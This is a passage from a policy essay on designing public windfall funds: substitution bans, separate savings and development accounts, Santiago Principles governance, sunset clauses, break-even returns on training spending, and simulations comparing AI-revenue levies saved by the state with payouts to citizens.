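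Investment-only rules have a mixed record. Botswana's rule directed money into roads and schools, but it depended on how spending was labelled, and new industries did not follow. A dividend is harder to mislabel because residents know whether the cash has arrived. Alaska's dividend cut poverty without a measurable fall in employment. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed regular payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, so they suggest linking it to total output or capital. A dividend set as a percentage of the fund adjusts automatically in a similar way, but it also shrinks when markets fall.

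A ban on substitution is meant to ensure that fund money adds to existing government spending. American lawmakers usually write that new money must "supplement, not supplant" existing money. Minnesota's voters put such a clause into the state constitution in 2008, when they raised the sales tax to pay for conservation, parks and the arts. The clause requires the new money to add to "traditional sources of funding" and not replace them.

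A ban on using the fund to replace existing spending is hard to enforce because it is hard to tell what the government would have spent anyway. Legislators can evade the ban by cutting a programme the year before the fund opens, by moving existing programmes into the fund, or by letting inflation erode a fixed amount. Title I, the main federal grant for schools with many poor pupils, requires school districts to distribute state and local money without regard to which schools get the grant. Districts must also spend at least 90 percent of what they spent the previous year. A district that cut its spending by 10 percent every year could meet the second requirement and still be down to 59 percent of its original spending after five years.

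Earmarking money for a purpose raises spending on it, but by less than the amount earmarked. The economists William Evans and Ping Zhang found that, in American states that reserve lottery profits for schools, each extra dollar of profit raised state spending on schools by 50 to 70 cents.

A better clause would fix the baseline before the fund opened, raise it each year with wages, and count spending from every source. Cutting off a training centre as the penalty would punish its students for the legislature's decision. If the fund also pays into the general budget, the law could reduce that payment instead, so that legislators who broke the rule would lose money they wanted. No fund in the tables has tried this, so the argument for it is based on incentives rather than observed results.

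### Separate accounts for savings and development

Alberta and Alaska set up oil funds in the same year. Alberta kept its business loans inside the fund, and Rietveld points out that the province then had to pay in regularly just to cover the losses. Alaska's bad development loans were outside the Permanent Fund. The two places were similar in many ways, so the comparison is fairly good evidence for keeping such loans in a separate account. Alaska's fund also had constitutional protection and a popular dividend, which probably explain part of the difference.

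Abu Dhabi separates its savings from Mubadala in the same way. Ireland also matches each fund's assets to the date when it will need the money. The Future Ireland Fund aims to hold 80 percent global shares and 20 percent global bonds. The Irish Statute Book's *Future Ireland Fund and Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund Act 2024* (2024) also created the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund, which holds bonds that mature within about three years because it can pay out in a downturn or for environmental projects. The NTMA kept both funds in cash and short-term euro bonds during 2025, and they earned 2.2 percent, barely more than inflation. The Future Ireland Fund began moving into shares in January 2026.

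NERI, a research institute backed by Irish trade unions, argues that Ireland should invest its windfall domestically and that the fund will do little to reduce the costs of ageing. But Irish unemployment is about 5 percent, so a large domestic building programme would compete with exporters for workers. Smaller investments that remove a specific obstacle make more sense. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council notes that the electricity grid may limit new data centres, and a stronger grid would also help other industries. A development account could pay for grid upgrades without drawing on the savings.

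Holding the endowment abroad also doesn't guarantee that it is diversified. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds tracked the direct investments that funds disclosed and found that the US share rose from about 28 percent in 2021 to more than 41 percent in 2025. The money was as concentrated in 2025 as if it had been split evenly among about five countries, down from nine. The funds remained well diversified across industries, but a government that relies on AI revenue would still have to check how much of its American portfolio depends on AI.

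### Who decides, who checks and when the money stops

The best-known standards for these funds are the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary guidelines that a group of countries with sovereign wealth funds agreed on in 2008 with help from the IMF. A fund that follows them has a clear purpose, published rules for deposits and withdrawals, managers who can work independently of politicians, and audited accounts. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds promotes the principles, and its members publish assessments of their own compliance.

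Endorsing the Santiago Principles does not guarantee that a fund follows them. Botswana helped write them, but in 2024 its Pula Fund still didn't follow the one on published rules. The principles were partly a response to fears in the US and Europe that foreign governments would use their funds for political ends. They cover how a fund invests and reports, and are little help in judging whether a training grant or an industrial park is worth its cost.

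Independent managers seem to protect savings. Canada's pension board keeps its assets legally separate from the government's general finances, as the Hoover Institution notes, and the NTMA takes advice from a six-member committee with four members from outside the agency. Even Norway's well-run fund has political disputes over which companies to exclude. Independence helps less with development spending, because somebody still has to decide what the region needs.

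The argument for regional seats is that local members know which employers are hiring and which pipes are failing, and the Iron Range agency saved money by bringing a school district and a city together on one site. But local members also want projects in their own areas, as they did on Virginia's tobacco commission. Its 2015 reform kept the legislators but added an outside review of each project. Comparing grants in the same region before and after that change would help to test the reviews, and the commission's public database of awards should make this possible.

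Outside evaluation is useful only if evaluators ask whether the spending works, and ask early enough to find out. Irish law requires the fiscal council to assess the state's economic and fiscal position each year, as it did in an August letter to the finance minister (Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026)). The assessment helps determine whether the government should make its full deposits, but it doesn't cover whether any spending works. The council's wider warnings have had limited effect, and almost 30 percent of the growth in Irish public spending since the 2024 budget came from overruns. Auditors in Minnesota and Virginia went further, and legislators changed the law after reading their reports. But the auditors arrived after the money had been spent, when nobody could reconstruct a good comparison group. A fund that gave out scarce training places by lottery would have one from the start,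 at almost no cost.

A sunset clause ends a programme on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This suits capacity projects, which should be able to continue without the fund, as factories in the Tennessee Valley did. But an expiry date can end a programme that works. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, although its wage insurance probably paid for itself. Requiring an evaluation and a vote on its findings before the expiry date would reduce that risk.

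### How much capacity spending has to earn

Suppose a region receives $10 billion a year for five years and can earn 3 percent a year after inflation. If it saves everything, the fund grows to:

10 × (1.03⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $53 billion

Three percent of that is about $1.6 billion a year, which the region can spend indefinitely. If it instead spends 40 percent of the windfall, $4 billion a year, on training, infrastructure and new firms, the fund reaches only $32 billion and pays about $0.96 billion a year. To be worth it, the programmes have to permanently raise residents' incomes by more than the $0.64 billion a year the region gives up, which is a return of about 3.2 percent on the $20 billion spent.

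If half of the $20 billion replaces spending the government would have made anyway, the $10 billion of new spending has to produce the whole $0.64 billion, so its return must double from 3.2 to 6.4 percent.

The programmes must raise incomes more to break even for the government's budget than for residents. Income from the fund goes straight to the treasury, whereas a worker's raise mostly goes to the worker. If the region collects 30 percent of extra income in tax, its programmes would have to raise incomes by about $2.1 billion a year to replace the lost $0.64 billion of public revenue. A local government with few taxes, like Alaska's, would need a much larger rise in incomes.

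Good training can meet these thresholds. A place at Per Scholas costs about $8,000. To match the fund's return over ten years, the training must raise a trainee's earnings by about $940 a year, or twice that if half the spending is substitution. Trainees in one trial gained about $4,900 a year in the second and third years. St. Nick's Alliance, whose trainees had no detectable gain, would miss both thresholds. Choosing the right programme therefore matters even more than preventing substitution.

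Scale is the harder problem. At that price, $4 billion would buy 500,000 places a year, about 100 times the number of people San Antonio's citywide programme has placed in jobs so far. If the region could find only 50,000 good places a year, it should spend $400 million on them and keep the rest in the fund.

### Paying citizens now or building a fund

Instead of saving the money or spending it on training, a government can give it directly to citizens. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares this option with building a public fund, using a computer model of 2,000 households in which robots and AI take over most tasks. The model represents a country like Britain, which buys AI from foreign companies. Those companies charge more than the service costs to provide, and the surplus, about 13 percent of national output, leaves the country each year as licence fees.

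The table gives three of the outcomes once automation is well advanced. The Gini coefficient here measures wealth inequality, from 0 when every household owns the same amount to 1 when one household owns everything.

| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI taxes (% of output) | Government's net worth (multiple of output) | Wealth Gini | Capital owned abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on the AI surplus | 0 | 0.9 | 0.544 | 69% |
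| 10% levy on AI revenue, saved by the state | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fees, paid to citizens | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.506 | 40% |

The levy triples the government's net worth but hardly changes inequality. Paying the money to citizens results in the lowest inequality but leaves the government no richer than before. Wossnig would save at least part of the revenue, but treats the choice between saving it and paying it out as a political one.

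The two policies use different taxes as well as different ways of spending the money, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of saving. Foreign ownership falls further when citizens get the cash, although Wossnig credits saving with bringing ownership of the economy back home. The tax on licence fees probably explains this result, because it leaves the foreign companies with less to reinvest. Testing the same tax with the money saved and with it paid out would separate the two effects.

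The model also depends on assumptions nobody can check yet. In one version, AI companies respond to the taxes by supplying less of their service, and output falls to about four fifths of its untaxed level. Wages settle at around 40 percent of national income if automation creates no new kinds of work, and around 60 percent if new work keeps pace. Unemployment varies by more than 20 percentage points depending on how readily lost tasks turn into lost jobs, which is the assumption Wossnig is least sure of.

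For a fund meant to build capacity, the model's most important assumption is that retraining doesn't change the amount of new work. Several American proposals would reserve AI taxes for workers. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wants an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed a 10 percent surcharge on AI usage, with the revenue kept for displaced workers. Wossnig groups such schemes with cash payments because they reduce inequality without adding to public savings. They could do more if they helped create new kinds of work, but the model can't show whether retraining would do that.

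A second simulation, *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), does include retraining for displaced workers. It compares its own scheme, built around a public fund and tax relief on earnings, with six alternatives over 50 years, including retraining and an ordinary sovereign wealth fund. When wages' share of income falls by more than 40 percent, the scheme steadies public revenue and lowers poverty compared with today's taxes. That result is qualitative and does not show whether the fund would do better than retraining.
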